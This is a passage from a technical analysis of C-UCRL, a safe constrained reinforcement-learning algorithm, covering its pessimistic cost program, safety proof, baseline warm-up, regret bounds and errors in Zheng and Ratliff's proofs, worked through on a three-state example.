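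| Cost limit | Σ c̃ᵢ(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ dᵢ for every i |

The robust linear program has the same number of variables and constraints as the program for known means. Only its cost limits are robust.

Underestimating a cost can put the agent over the limit, but overestimating a reward can only make it earn less than it expected, because the limit doesn't involve rewards. Acting on an overestimated reward also tends to correct the estimate. Consider a bandit with two arms and no costs. The agent knows almost exactly that the first arm's average reward is 0.5. The second arm's average reward is 0.9, but after a few pulls its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1. A pessimistic agent compares 0.5 with 0.3, chooses the first arm and never learns that the second is better. An optimistic agent compares 0.5 with 1 and pulls the second arm. If that arm's average reward were only 0.35, the optimistic agent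 would earn 0.15 less per pull than it would from the first arm, until the top of the second arm's interval fell below 0.5.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this as a lemma for bandits. Suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean, and the agent picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. The best arm's mean is at most that upper end, and the chosen arm's mean is at least the lower end of its interval. The reward lost on one pull is therefore at most the length of that interval, and pulling the arm shortens it.

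*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts C-UCRL with an episodic algorithm that is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, adding a bonus to the estimated rewards and subtracting one from the estimated costs. In the three-state example with widths of 0.05, subtracting would lower the costs of the three moves to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.55, while staying would still cost 0. The limit would become 0.75 f ≤ 0.2, where f is the share of time each move takes. The agent would choose f = 4/15, and its policy would have a true average cost of 0.24.

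### The example with widths of 0.05

Suppose that every interval in the example has a width of 0.05 and that every estimate equals the true mean. The pessimistic costs of the moves are then 0.25, 0.15 and 0.65. Staying has a pessimistic cost of 0.05 in each state, because the agent can't rule out a cost that high.

The width adds 0.05 to the cost of every step, whatever the agent does, so the pessimistic average cost is 0.9 f + 0.05. The limit requires 0.9 f + 0.05 ≤ 0.2, so f can be at most 1/6.

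| | Means known | Widths of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time per move, f | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Chance of navigating, if equal in all states | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| True average reward | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| True average cost | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The agent loses a quarter of its reward even though the estimates are exactly right, because it has to allow for error in them. Giving every estimate the same width w has the same effect as lowering the limit from d to d − w. At w = 0.2 the agent can only stay put forever, and above that the program has no solution, so the agent has to use its baseline policy.

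The optimistic rewards are 0.55, 0.35 and 1 (capped) for the moves and 0.05 for staying. At f = 1/6 they average about 0.342, above the policy's true average of 0.3 but below the 0.4 of the best policy within the limit. In an ordinary optimistic algorithm, the optimistic value is at least as high as the true optimum as long as the intervals hold, and the regret proof depends on this. Here the pessimistic costs exclude the best policy, so a regret proof for C-UCRL has to account separately for the reward lost by excluding it.

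Pessimism about costs can also discourage exploration. In the example, each lap earns 1.8 and costs 0.9, so one unit of average cost is worth two units of reward. If the interval of one pair widens by 0.01, the pair's optimistic reward rises by at most 0.01. Its pessimistic cost also rises by 0.01, which is worth 0.02 of reward, so the added uncertainty makes the pair less attractive.

Suppose the agent has stayed in state 1 so often that the width there is 0.01, while all other widths are still 0.05. When the widths were equal, it made no difference which state the agent stayed in, but now the best solution has it stay only in state 1. Then f rises to about 0.186 and the average reward to 0.335, but the agent learns nothing more about staying in states 2 and 3. Zheng and Ratliff need good estimates for every pair in their regret bound, and they get them by returning to the baseline policy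 in each episode.

### The algorithm, step by step

The user supplies δ, a baseline policy and a number of steps h. In episode k, C-UCRL does the following:

1. It runs the baseline policy for h steps and records the state, action, reward and costs at each one.
2. It updates the visit counts and the average reward and costs of every pair, using all the data since the very first step, including data from the policies it learned in earlier episodes.
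3. It computes the widths, the optimistic rewards and the pessimistic costs. A pair that the agent has never visited gets the value 1 for both, since its width is above 1 and the cap applies.
4. It solves the robust linear program once and obtains a table ỹ.
5. It turns ỹ into a policy by division, as for known means.
6. It runs this policy for (k − 1)h steps, without changing it, and goes on to the next episode.

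In the first episode, (k − 1)h is zero, so the agent runs only the baseline. With h = 100, it first runs a learned policy at step 201, for 100 steps. The third episode has 100 baseline steps and 200 steps of a new policy, and so on. After 50 episodes, the baseline accounts for about 4% of all steps.

The agent doesn't react to new data within an episode, so it follows a new policy to the end even if the first few steps bring unexpectedly high costs. The guarantee still holds, because the policy was within the limit under every cost in the box, and the box contains the true costs unless the intervals have failed. A designer might still want to add an early stop that switches the agent to the baseline. This is always permissible, but each extra switch brings the transient costs that follow any change of policy.

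### The safety proof

We assume from here on that every interval holds for every pair, cost and episode. By the calculation above, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this assumption, everything that follows holds with certainty.

Take any episode k and any cost i. The true mean c̄ᵢ(s,a) is at most ĉᵢ(s,a) + w(s,a) because the interval holds, and at most 1 because no cost exceeds 1. So c̄ᵢ(s,a) ≤ c̃ᵢ(s,a) for every pair. Multiplying both sides by ỹ(s,a), which isn't negative, and adding up over all pairs gives

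Σ c̄ᵢ(s,a) ỹ(s,a) ≤ Σ c̃ᵢ(s,a) ỹ(s,a) ≤ dᵢ

The second inequality is the cost limit in the robust program. The left side is the true average cost of the policy that the agent obtains from ỹ, so Cᵢ(π̃ₖ) ≤ dᵢ. The only other policy the agent runs is the baseline, which is within the limits by assumption, so C-UCRL is δ-safe.

The proof relies on exact transitions, a safe baseline and intervals that hold simultaneously. Exact transitions are needed to equate the left side with the policy's average cost, because ỹ gives the policy's true shares of time only if P is exact. This step also needs the previous section's condition that each policy settles into a single group of states wherever it starts.

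The baseline matters because the agent runs it at the start of every episode. If the baseline's average cost were above the limit, the algorithm would violate the limit in every episode, no matter how good its estimates were. The intervals have to hold simultaneously because the program's choice of ỹ depends on the estimates. Among many pairs, it tends to select those with low estimated costs, and some of these estimates are low only by chance. An interval that holds 90% of the time for a pair chosen in advance may hold much less often for a pair chosen this way.

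The safety proof doesn't depend on the rewards or on the optimality of ỹ, because any table that satisfies the constraints gives a safe policy. If a solver runs out of time and returns a feasible but suboptimal table, the agent loses some reward but stays within the limit. A designer can also change the objective, for example by adding a bonus for rarely visited pairs, without proving safety again.

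The recent paper *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* uses the same inequality differently. It picks a policy using the low ends of the cost intervals, then bounds that policy's true cost from above by its estimated costs plus widths, weighted by the time it spends in each state-action pair. Because the transitions are unknown in that paper, the bound must hold for every plausible transition table. As in the first episode, the agent then chooses at random between this policy and the baseline, running the baseline often enough that the average cost over the two policies stays within the limit.

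With widths of 0.05 in the three-state example, the policy with f = 4/15 has an upper bound of 0.29 on its cost. If the agent knows that the baseline's cost is 0.06, it must run the baseline in about 39% of episodes to bring the average down to the limit of 0.2. The random mixture then meets the limit, but the new policy may not meet it on its own. C-UCRL requires every policy it runs to meet the limit.

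### A mismatch between the width and the counts

The confidence intervals in C-UCRL contain a small error. Their width uses tₖ, the start time of episode k, but the agent computes it after the h baseline steps that follow, and the visit counts include those steps. A count can therefore be larger than tₖ, but the union bound covers only counts from 1 to tₖ.

The gap is largest in the first episode, where t₁ = 1. The proof then covers pairs with a single visit, but with h = 100 a pair can have up to 100 visits. The printed width is about 55% of what it would be with t = 100. The lemma states that the intervals hold in every episode, but there is no valid proof of this for the first episode.

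The simplest repair is to let t be the time when the agent solves the program. Every count is then at most t, and the proof holds as written. With h = 100, this makes the intervals about 5% wider in the second episode and less than 0.1% wider in the fourteenth. Replacing t³ by N², as described earlier, would also work, because the width then no longer depends on time.

The algorithm is δ-safe even without a repair. The agent never runs the policy from the first program, because the first episode has no steps left for it. From the second episode on, at least h steps precede each episode, so a count is always less than twice tₖ. Covering the missing counts at most doubles the failure probability of those episodes. Even if it doubled at every time step from the second onward, the total failure probability would be about 0.78 δ.

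The real figure is much lower because the union bound allocates some failure probability to every time step, while the agent solves only one program per episode. In the three-state example with h = 100 and δ = 0.1, the terms for the programs the agent uses sum to less than 0.00002.

The error probably arose when Zheng and Ratliff added the baseline phase to UCRL2. In UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues count only the visits before tₖ and compute the policy at tₖ, so the time and the counts match.

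## The baseline policy and the first solvable program

Before its first step, a C-UCRL agent has no data, so every pessimistic cost is at its cap of 1. Since the time shares of any policy add up to 1, its pessimistic average cost is also 1. If the limit d is below 1, no policy passes, not even one that is completely harmless. (A footnote by Zheng and Ratliff gives the condition as d > 1, an obvious slip for d < 1.)

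A few observations don't change this. In the three-state example with δ = 0.1, a pair needs ten visits within the first 100 steps before its pessimistic cost can fall below 1, even if every observed cost was 0.

The agent therefore has to be given a safe policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) makes the same assumption for an episodic algorithm, also because the agent starts with no information from which to work out a safe policy. That paper also requires the baseline's cost to be strictly below the limit. The slack, the gap between the two, largely determines how long the agent has to run the baseline before it can rely on its own program.

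### How long the warm-up takes

The following calculation assumes that every estimate equals the true mean and that the baseline visits each pair exactly as often as expected. It also takes t in the width to be the time when the agent solves the program, which is the repair suggested in the previous section. With twelve means and δ = 0.1, the width after N visits is

w = √( L / (2N) ), where L = log(40π²t³)

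After t steps, the baseline, which stays with probability 0.8, has stayed 4t/15 times in each state and has made each move t/15 times.

The policy with the lowest pessimistic cost is to stay in one state forever. Its estimated cost is 0, so its pessimistic cost equals the confidence width for staying. The program has no solution until this width falls to 0.2, which takes 12.5·L visits to the state-action pair. This first happens at t = 1,290, when L is about 27.5 and the agent needs about 343 visits and has about 344.

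For the baseline itself to pass, its pessimistic cost must be at most 0.2. The baseline spends 80% of its time staying and 20% moving. Each move has a quarter as many visits as staying, so its width is twice as large:

0.06 + 0.8·w(stay) + 0.2·2·w(stay) = 0.06 + 1.2·w(stay) ≤ 0.2

The width for staying must therefore fall to about 0.117, which happens after about 4,280 steps. In a real run, visit counts typically vary by several percent, so both times would vary too.

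The same calculation works for any baseline. A pair with time share y₀(s,a) has about y₀(s,a)·t visits, so its width adds √y₀(s,a)·√(L/(2t)) to the baseline's pessimistic cost. As long as no cost reaches the cap, the baseline passes when

t = L · ( Σ √y₀(s,a) )² / ( 2·slack² )

The squared sum is between 1 and SA, the number of pairs. It is 5.4 in the example, close to the maximum of 6. A baseline that uses only a few pairs passes sooner because its average includes fewer uncertain costs.

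Because L grows slowly with t, the time grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the slack. The table shows the effect of lowering the limit with the same baseline.

| Cost limit d | Slack of the baseline | Steps until some policy passes | Steps until the baseline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1,290 | 4,280 |
| 0.13 | 0.07 | 3,370 | 19,600 |
| 0.095 | 0.035 | 6,740 | 88,500 |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 13,200 | 1,300,000 |

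Halving the baseline's slack makes the baseline take about 4.5 times as long to pass. The time until some policy passes grows much more slowly, because that policy has no cost and so its slack is the full limit d. A baseline with an average cost of exactly d would never pass under these assumptions, but the agent could still find another policy that did.

The program first becomes solvable at 1,290 steps, but the agent can then only stand still and earn nothing, while the baseline earns 0.12 per step. At 2,000 steps, the best policy that passes earns about 0.05. It reaches 0.12 at 4,280 steps, the same point at which the baseline passes, because in this example all policies that move equally often have the same pessimistic cost. An agent that switched to its learned policy earlier would also move less often than under the baseline, so it would learn more slowly about the moves, which it most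 needs to learn about.

### What Zheng and Ratliff assume about the start

The analysis of C-UCRL assumes that the program has a solution in every episode. Zheng and Ratliff acknowledge that it may not have one in the first episode. In practice, they suggest extending that episode until the baseline passes the pessimistic test, and they leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. The example supports this remedy, because the learned policy stops being worse than the baseline at the same point.

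However, they also claim that once the baseline has passed, it is certain to pass in all later episodes. This is false for the width they print, which depends on the episode's start time. In the first episode that time is 1, so L is about 6, and the baseline passes after about 824 steps. The second episode starts at step 825, where L is about 26. After another 100 baseline steps, the width for staying is 0.23 and the baseline's pessimistic cost is about 0.33. No policy passes any more, so the program has no solution.

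Using the time when the agent solves the program removes this jump, but new observations can still raise an estimated cost and push the baseline back over the limit. The agent can prevent this by keeping the lowest upper bound computed so far for each mean cost. Old bounds remain valid because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once. The pessimistic costs then never rise, so once the baseline's pessimistic cost is within the limit, it stays there.

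The method already assumes that the baseline is safe, so the test does not check this. The test is necessary only because the program does not use the assumption and computes the baseline's cost from the individual pairs, as it would for any other policy. An agent whose program has no solution can safely keep running the baseline.

Zheng and Ratliff also leave the choice of the baseline and of h, the number of baseline steps per episode, to heuristics. They suggest choosing h from the baseline's mixing time, which the agent can compute from the known transitions. The mixing time is a poor guide for the warm-up because it doesn't account for the size of the slack or the number of visits the intervals need. In the example, the chance of being in any given state is within one percentage point of 1/3 after about 13 steps, wherever the agent started, but the warm-up takes thousands of steps because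 the slack is small and the intervals need many visits.

The paper suggests choosing the baseline using prior information about which states are safe. In the simulations, the researchers knew the true costs and chose the baseline by hand: pulling both arms of the bandit equally often, staying with probability 0.8 in the three-state example, and taking two routes equally often in a grid world. A designer who doesn't know the true costs needs other evidence that the baseline is safe, such as records from an existing controller.

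### A baseline that tries everything

C-UCRL also requires the baseline to visit every state-action pair with a positive long-run frequency. The regret bound depends on this requirement, but the safety proof doesn't.

Zheng and Ratliff derive the requirement from the assumption that the baseline's Markov chain is irreducible and aperiodic, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other and isn't limited to returning to a state at fixed intervals. This ensures that the baseline visits every state, but not that it takes every action in each one. If moves in the three-state example sometimes fail, "always navigate" satisfies both conditions but never chooses to stay. The baseline must therefore also give every action a positive probability in every state. In the grid world, a policy that only follows two routes is unlikely to do this, since following them doesn't require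 trying all four directions in every cell.

A baseline policy that has to try every action also tries the dangerous ones. During the 4,280-step warm-up, the agent makes the move with a mean cost of 0.6 about 285 times, which accounts for about 171 of the 257 units of expected cost. The limit on average cost would allow 856 units over the same period, so the agent can make these moves and still stay well below it in expectation.

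The requirement makes no sense if a single visit is catastrophic. If an action drives the rover off a cliff, having the baseline take it only once in a million steps doesn't make learning about it any safer. The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of visits, so the agent would need just as many falls to reach a given width, spread over more time. The designer has to remove such actions from the model beforehand, because an agent using C-UCRL can only find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them. The agent can also use the known transitions to find moves that might lead to a state where only such actions are left.

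The requirement is also stricter than necessary for actions that are merely costly. An action that the baseline never takes keeps a pessimistic cost of 1, but a policy can still take it a small share of the time if the rest of the policy's pessimistic cost is low enough. With the bonus suggested earlier for rarely visited pairs, the program's solution could determine when to try such an action.

### Other ways to start safely

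Several later algorithms also start from a strictly safe policy but assume that its average cost is known. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* runs this policy until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. In the three-state example, that midpoint is 0.13, so the baseline would have to run for about 19,600 steps instead of 4,280.

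The longer wait leaves half of the slack for the agent to use on better policies. When the baseline's pessimistic cost is exactly 0.2, any mixture of the baseline with a policy of higher pessimistic cost fails the test. When it is 0.13, a mixture can pass while following the best policy within the limit about 42% of the time. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a similar mixture in a proof. The share it allows the optimal policy grows with the slack and shrinks with the uncertainty about that policy.

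An agent that knows the baseline's cost c₀ doesn't have to wait at all. It can use c₀ directly and be pessimistic only about the other policy in the mixture. If that policy has a pessimistic cost c̃ above the limit, the largest share η it can have satisfies

(1 − η)·c₀ + η·c̃ = d, so η = (d − c₀) / (c̃ − c₀)

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses this formula in its regret proof for bandits with a known safe action. With no data, c̃ is 1 and η is about 15% in the example, which leaves the baseline the 85% calculated earlier. The agent can follow any policy for 15% of the time from the first step. After 1,290 steps, when C-UCRL's own program permits only standing still, the share for the best policy within the limit would be about 30%, and the mixture would earn about 0.20 per step.

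*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) applies this idea to whole episodes, with the same random choice between a safe and an optimistic policy as in the previous section. The agent always chooses the optimistic policy with high enough probability to keep exploring. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar mixture with several objectives, and run only the safe policy if their program has no solution. In their method too, the optimistic policy may exceed the limit if run alone.

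C-UCRL could avoid this problem by mixing the two tables of time shares and computing a single policy from the mixture. That policy would meet the limit. If the baseline takes every action in every state, the mixed policy does too. The agent can then reach every state from every other, which also removes the earlier problem of policies getting stuck in separate groups of states.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can measure the cost by running the policy. Li and colleagues average the total cost per episode and stop when the estimated slack is three times the half-width of its confidence interval. They prove that with high probability this takes at most

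1 + 8H²·log(4nT/δ) / slack²

episodes, where H is the number of steps to which each limit applies, n the number of limits and T the number of episodes. This also grows as one over the slack squared, but the agent needs only one interval per limit instead of one for every pair. In a continuing process like the three-state example, successive costs aren't independent, so the interval would have to be wider.

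Another approach transfers knowledge between similar state-action pairs. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Their agent starts with a set of safe state-action pairs among which it can move freely, and a bound on how much the transitions of any two pairs differ. It tries safe pairs to learn about similar ones that may be dangerous, and it tries a new pair only after establishing that the pair is safe. With high probability, it never takes a dangerous action.

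Their problem is the reverse of C-UCRL's, since the rewards are known (a negative one marks an immediate danger) and the agent learns the transitions. For C-UCRL, the similarity would have to be between costs. If the mean costs of two pairs differ by at most Δ, then the upper bound for one pair plus Δ is an upper bound for the other. If the agent knows that staying costs the same in all three states of the example, it can pool the three sets of visits, and the program has a solution after about 370 steps instead of 1,290. This saving depends on the claim of similarity being correct, because an understated Δ would make the upper bounds too low.

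If no safe policy is known, the agent has to accept some violations at the start. Li and colleagues handle this case with two learning algorithms that work against each other. One looks for policies with low costs, and the other shifts weight to the limits those policies exceed most or come closest to exceeding. They stop once the accumulated margin below every limit is large enough. The safe policy is then a random choice among the policies tried so far. The total violation is at most H times the number of episodes in this phase, and with high probability every later policy is safe. The method isn't δ-safe, because policies in the first phase can exceed the limit.

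## How much reward the caution costs

An agent that has to establish that a policy is safe before running it earns less than an agent that knows every mean. Regret measures the difference. Let π̄ be the best policy within the limits, which is usually randomised, and let πₜ be the policy the agent runs at step t. The regret over T steps is

Δ(T) = Σₜ [ J(π̄) − J(πₜ) ]

The regret sum uses each policy's long-run average reward, so luck in the observed rewards and transient effects after a policy change don't affect it. Zheng and Ratliff call this pseudo-regret. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, C-UCRL runs only policies within the limits, so no term of the sum is negative. An algorithm that exceeds the limits can have negative regret, so low regret means little without a safety guarantee.

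In episode k, C-UCRL runs the baseline π₀ for h steps and a learned policy π̃ₖ for (k − 1)h steps, so the episode adds

Δₖ = h·[ J(π̄) − J(π₀) ] + (k − 1)h·[ J(π̄) − J(π̃ₖ) ]

In the three-state example, the best policy earns a reward of 0.4 per step and the baseline earns 0.12, so each baseline step loses 0.28 relative to the best policy. With h = 100, the first 50 episodes contain 5,000 baseline steps, which lose 1,400 in total, or about 0.011 per step averaged over the whole run. The loss from the learned policies is harder to bound.

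Zheng and Ratliff's regret bound grows as T^(3/4) over T steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the bound on average loss per step falls as T^(−1/4). Halving that average takes 16 times as many steps, whereas it would take four times as many if the regret bound were of order √T.

### How far pessimism moves the best policy

Assume that the intervals hold and that the baseline passes the pessimistic test. The agent's program is then the program for known means with each cost raised by ε_c(s,a) and each reward raised by ε_r(s,a). Both amounts lie between 0 and 2w(s,a), because each estimate is within w(s,a) of the mean and the agent adds w(s,a) to it.

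Let ȳ be the best policy's table of time shares and y₀ the baseline's. If the raised costs exclude ȳ, let y′ be the table on the straight line from y₀ to ȳ at which the pessimistic cost first reaches d. This table is a mixture of the baseline and the best policy, and it satisfies the constraints of the agent's program.

Now define the reward gap and the cost gap between the best policy and the baseline:

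α = J(π̄) − J(π₀), β = C(π̄) − C(π₀)

Reward and cost both change at a constant rate along the line, so lowering cost by one unit lowers reward by α/β units. If the best policy uses the whole limit, β is the baseline's slack. The ratio is therefore large when the baseline earns little reward and its cost is close to the limit.

The amount of cost to give up follows from two facts. The pessimistic cost of y′ is exactly d, so its true cost is d − Σ ε_c(s,a) y′(s,a). The true cost of ȳ is at most d. The difference between the true costs is therefore at most Σ ε_c(s,a) y′(s,a), and

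J(ȳ) − J(y′) ≤ (α/β) · Σ ε_c(s,a) y′(s,a)

The agent maximises optimistic rewards, so instead of y′ it may choose a table ỹ with a lower true reward. This lowers its true reward by at most a further Σ ε_r(s,a) ỹ(s,a), because the optimistic reward of ỹ exceeds its true reward by exactly this amount.

Zheng and Ratliff's lemma has the same ratio but a looser form:

J(ȳ) − J(ỹ) ≤ (2α/β) · Σ ε_c(s,a) + Σ ε_r(s,a)

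Their proposition then replaces every ε by its largest possible value, 2w, and allows for m limits:

J(π̄) − J(π̃ₖ) ≤ 2(2αm/β + 1) · Σ w(s,a)

In the three-state example with exact estimates and widths of 0.05, the agent's policy earns 0.3 per step instead of 0.4, a true loss of 0.1. The reward gap is 0.28 and the cost gap is 0.14, so α/β = 2.

| | Loss per step |
|---|---|
| True loss | 0.1 |
| Ratio times the weighted width, 2 × 0.05 | 0.1 |
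| Lemma | 1.5 |
| Proposition | 3.0 |

The weighted form is exact here because the optimistic rewards lead to the same policy as the true rewards, and so add no loss. The proposition's bound on the loss is 3.0, although no reward is above 1.

Most of the looseness comes from adding up the widths of all six pairs without weighting them by the time spent in each. The weighted average of six widths of 0.05 is 0.05, but their sum is 0.3. Zheng and Ratliff add another factor of 2 by splitting the cost term into two parts and bounding each separately, although the parts largely cancel. The proposition must also hold when the estimates are off by a full width, and in this example they are off by less.

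The agent would lose 0.4 by standing still. The proposition guarantees a smaller loss only if all six widths are below 1/150, which takes about 600,000 visits to every pair.

The factor m is avoidable too. Zheng and Ratliff make one limit pessimistic at a time and apply the lemma m times. They use the same α/β each time, but the best policy changes after each step, and its ratio may change too. It is simpler to move from the baseline towards ȳ until the first pessimistic limit binds. If the best policy has a higher cost than the baseline on every limit, the weighted bound holds without the factor m, with β equal to the smallest cost gap.

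### How many visits the baseline guarantees

The widths shrink as the visit counts grow, so the proof next needs a lower bound on the counts. Zheng and Ratliff count only visits during the baseline phases. Let ρ be the smallest share of time that the baseline spends in any state-action pair. In the example, ρ is 1/15, the share of each move. Once the baseline's state frequencies have settled, it visits every pair at least ρh times in expectation during a phase of h steps.

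The actual number varies, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it, because where the agent is now affects where it will be next. The proof uses a result by Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012), in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*. They split a random walk into ξ interleaved walks, each made up of every ξ-th step, where ξ is the mixing time. Steps that far apart are nearly independent. For a pair with expected count ρh, the chance that the count falls short by a fraction ε or more is at most

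constant · exp( −ε²ρh / (72ξ) )

Zheng and Ratliff apply this to every pair in each of K phases. With probability at least 1 − δ, they obtain

Nₖ(s,a) ≥ (k − 1) · [ ρh − √( 72ξρh · log(φSAK/δ) ) ]

The number φ measures how far the agent's situation at the start of a phase is from the baseline's long-run frequencies. It is 1 if the two match. In the example, each phase starts in one particular state, so φ is 3.

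The formula omits the constant from the bound by Chung and colleagues and uses φ instead of √φ. Both differences affect only the logarithm, and because φ is never below 1, the second only makes the bound more cautious.

### Adding up the episodes

Suppose the square brackets contain at least ρh/2. Then every pair has at least (k − 1)ρh/2 visits, and every width in episode k is at most

√( L / ((k − 1)ρh) )

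where L is the logarithm in the width, taken at time T. Multiplying by the (k − 1)h steps of the learned policy and by the constants in the proposition gives the episode's loss:

2(2αm/β + 1) · SA · √( hL/ρ ) · √(k − 1)

Episodes get longer faster than the learned policies improve, so the loss per episode rises as √k. The sum of √k from k = 1 to K is about (2/3)K^(3/2), so the total loss grows as K^(3/2). The baseline phases add at most hK to this total, which grows more slowly.

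Since K episodes take T = hK(K + 1)/2 steps, K is less than √(2T/h). The sum is therefore of order T^(3/4), and multiplying by √L gives a bound of order T^(3/4)·√log(T/δ).

In the first T steps, the baseline runs for about √(2hT) steps. The widths of confidence intervals computed from that many observations shrink as T^(−1/4). The loss per step is proportional to these widths, so it shrinks at the same rate.

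### The reversed condition

The sum depends on the brackets being at least ρh/2. Zheng and Ratliff try to ensure this with a condition in the theorem:

δ ≤ φSAK · exp( −ρh / (288ξ) )

The inequality points the wrong way. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log(φSAK/δ) ≥ ρh / (288ξ)

and multiplying both sides by 72ξρh gives

72ξρh · log(φSAK/δ) ≥ (ρh)² / 4

The square root in the visit bound is therefore at least ρh/2, so the brackets contain at most ρh/2. The proof derives this upper bound correctly but then uses ρh/2 as a lower bound. The same condition appears in Zheng and Ratliff's conference paper and the extended version.

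With the inequality turned round, the condition becomes a minimum length for the baseline phase:

h ≥ (288ξ/ρ) · log(φSAK/δ)

For the example with K = 100, φ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 4,320 × log(6,000), or about 37,600, times the mixing time. Under the definition Chung and colleagues use, the mixing time over state-action pairs is 7 steps, so each baseline phase would need about 263,000 steps, or about 296,000 with φ = 3. Zheng and Ratliff's plots for this example end at around 300,000 steps in total.

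The value h = 100 satisfies the printed condition. Each phase then has 6.7 expected visits to a move, and the visit bound subtracts 171 from this. The result is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee a single visit.

The corrected theorem still has the rate T^(3/4), as long as h grows with the logarithm of K, but it doesn't guarantee much in practice. With h = 263,000, a hundred episodes take 1.3 billion steps, and the bound on the average loss is then about 0.5 per step, which is more than the 0.4 an agent would lose by never moving.

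The theorem is also stated to hold with probability 1 − δ, but its proof requires both the confidence intervals and the visit bound to hold. Each may fail with probability δ, so the proof gives only 1 − 2δ. Using δ/2 for each would give the stated 1 − δ.

A better proof could remove the need for long phases. The visit bound requires enough visits in every phase, but the widths depend only on the total across phases, so a surplus in one phase can offset a shortfall in another. In the example with h = 100, each move gets about 333 baseline visits in 50 phases, typically varying by only about 10. A bound on the total would have to account for the learned policies that run between the phases, since they determine where each phase starts.

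### Shorter episodes give T^(2/3)

The T^(3/4) rate comes from lengthening the learned phases in proportion to k. It isn't the best possible rate, even if the agent learns only from baseline steps.

Suppose instead that the learned phase in episode k lasts about h·kᵃ steps for some power a. The widths still shrink as 1/√k, so the learned policy loses an amount proportional to k^(a − 1/2) in episode k, and K^(a + 1/2) over K episodes. The baseline loses an amount proportional to K, and the whole run takes about K^(a + 1) steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

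| Learned phase in episode k | Loss from the baseline | Loss from learned policies | Total steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | K | K^(1/2) | K | T |
| h√k | K | K | K^(3/2) | T^(2/3) |
| hk | K | K^(3/2) | K² | T^(3/4) |
| hk² | K | K^(5/2) | K³ | T^(5/6) |

The best choice is a = 1/2, where the two losses grow equally fast. With a smaller power the agent spends too much time on the baseline, and with a larger one it follows outdated policies for too long.

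The rate T^(2/3) is typical of algorithms that explore and exploit in separate phases. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) reports the same rate for an earlier explore-then-exploit algorithm by Amani and others, in a bandit problem where the reward and the cost depend on the same unknown parameters.

A better bound doesn't always mean more reward. Over 127,500 steps with h = 100, the √k schedule would run the baseline for about 11% of the steps, compared with 4% in C-UCRL. In the three-state example, the learned policies also collect useful data, so the extra baseline steps would probably lose more reward than they gained.

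### What a rate of √T requires

A better rate than Zheng and Ratliff's T^(3/4) is possible. Their bound is still T^(3/4) when there is only one state, but *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* proves a bound of order √T for that case, under the same requirement that every policy's expected cost stays within the limit. Later episodic algorithms reach √T even with unknown transitions.

An analysis of C-UCRL that aims for √T has to use the data from the learned policies. The algorithm already uses these data, but the regret proof ignores them. In the three-state example, after 50 episodes with h = 100, the baseline alone has made each move about 333 times and stayed in each state about 1,333 times. With only these data and exact estimates, the best policy that passes earns 0.107 per step, less than the baseline. With the learned policies' 122,500 steps included, it earns roughly 0.33,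 if the learned policies moved about as often as the best policy does.

The analysis also has to weight the widths by time. The weighted widths of the policies that the agent runs have a convenient property: they add up to little, whatever the agent does. Each step in a pair adds that pair's current width, and the n-th visit finds a width of about √(L/(2n)). The sum of 1/√n up to N is at most 2√N, so

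Σₜ w(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ Σ √( 2L·N(s,a) ) ≤ √( 2L·SA·T )

The last step holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when all pairs have the same number of visits. This part of the loss requires no separate exploration.

The argument still holds despite C-UCRL's long episodes. The agent can visit a state-action pair many times in an episode with an outdated confidence width, but this matters much only when the episode at least doubles the pair's visit count. That can happen only about log T times per pair, and no episode is longer than about √(2hT) steps.

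The loss from pessimistic costs is harder to control. Its bound weights the widths by y′, the mixture of the baseline and the best policy, which the agent may never run. A bandit with three arms shows what can go wrong. The agent knows that one arm has no reward and no cost. It also knows almost exactly that the "familiar" arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and a mean cost of 0.3. The "uncertain" arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and a mean cost of 0.3, which the agent estimates correctly but with a width of 0.2. The limit is again 0.2.

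The best policy pulls the uncertain arm two thirds of the time and earns 0.4 per round. But the arm's pessimistic cost is 0.5, so the agent can pull it at most 40% of the time. Its optimistic reward is 0.8, so pulling it that often looks worth 0.32 per round. Pulling the familiar arm two thirds of the time is worth 0.333. The agent therefore chooses the familiar arm, learns nothing more about the uncertain one, and earns 0.067 less than the best policy in every round.

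C-UCRL avoids this problem only because its baseline keeps pulling every arm. An agent that isn't forced to explore needs an incentive to choose the uncertain arm.

### A reward bonus that outweighs the pessimism

The algorithm in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* provides that reason by making the reward bonus larger than the cost penalty. It raises each estimated cost by one width w(a), as C-UCRL does, but each estimated reward by b widths. It then chooses how often to pull each arm with the same kind of linear program:

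maximise Σ π(a)·[ r̂(a) + b·w(a) ] subject to Σ π(a)·[ ĉ(a) + w(a) ] ≤ d

For the known safe arm, the program uses the true mean cost directly. The multiple b has to be large enough that the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least J(π̄), even when the pessimistic costs exclude the best policy. The proof again uses a mixture:

1. Let W be the average width under the best policy, Σ π̄(a)·w(a). An estimated cost can be one width too high, and the program adds another, so the best policy's pessimistic cost is at most d + 2W.
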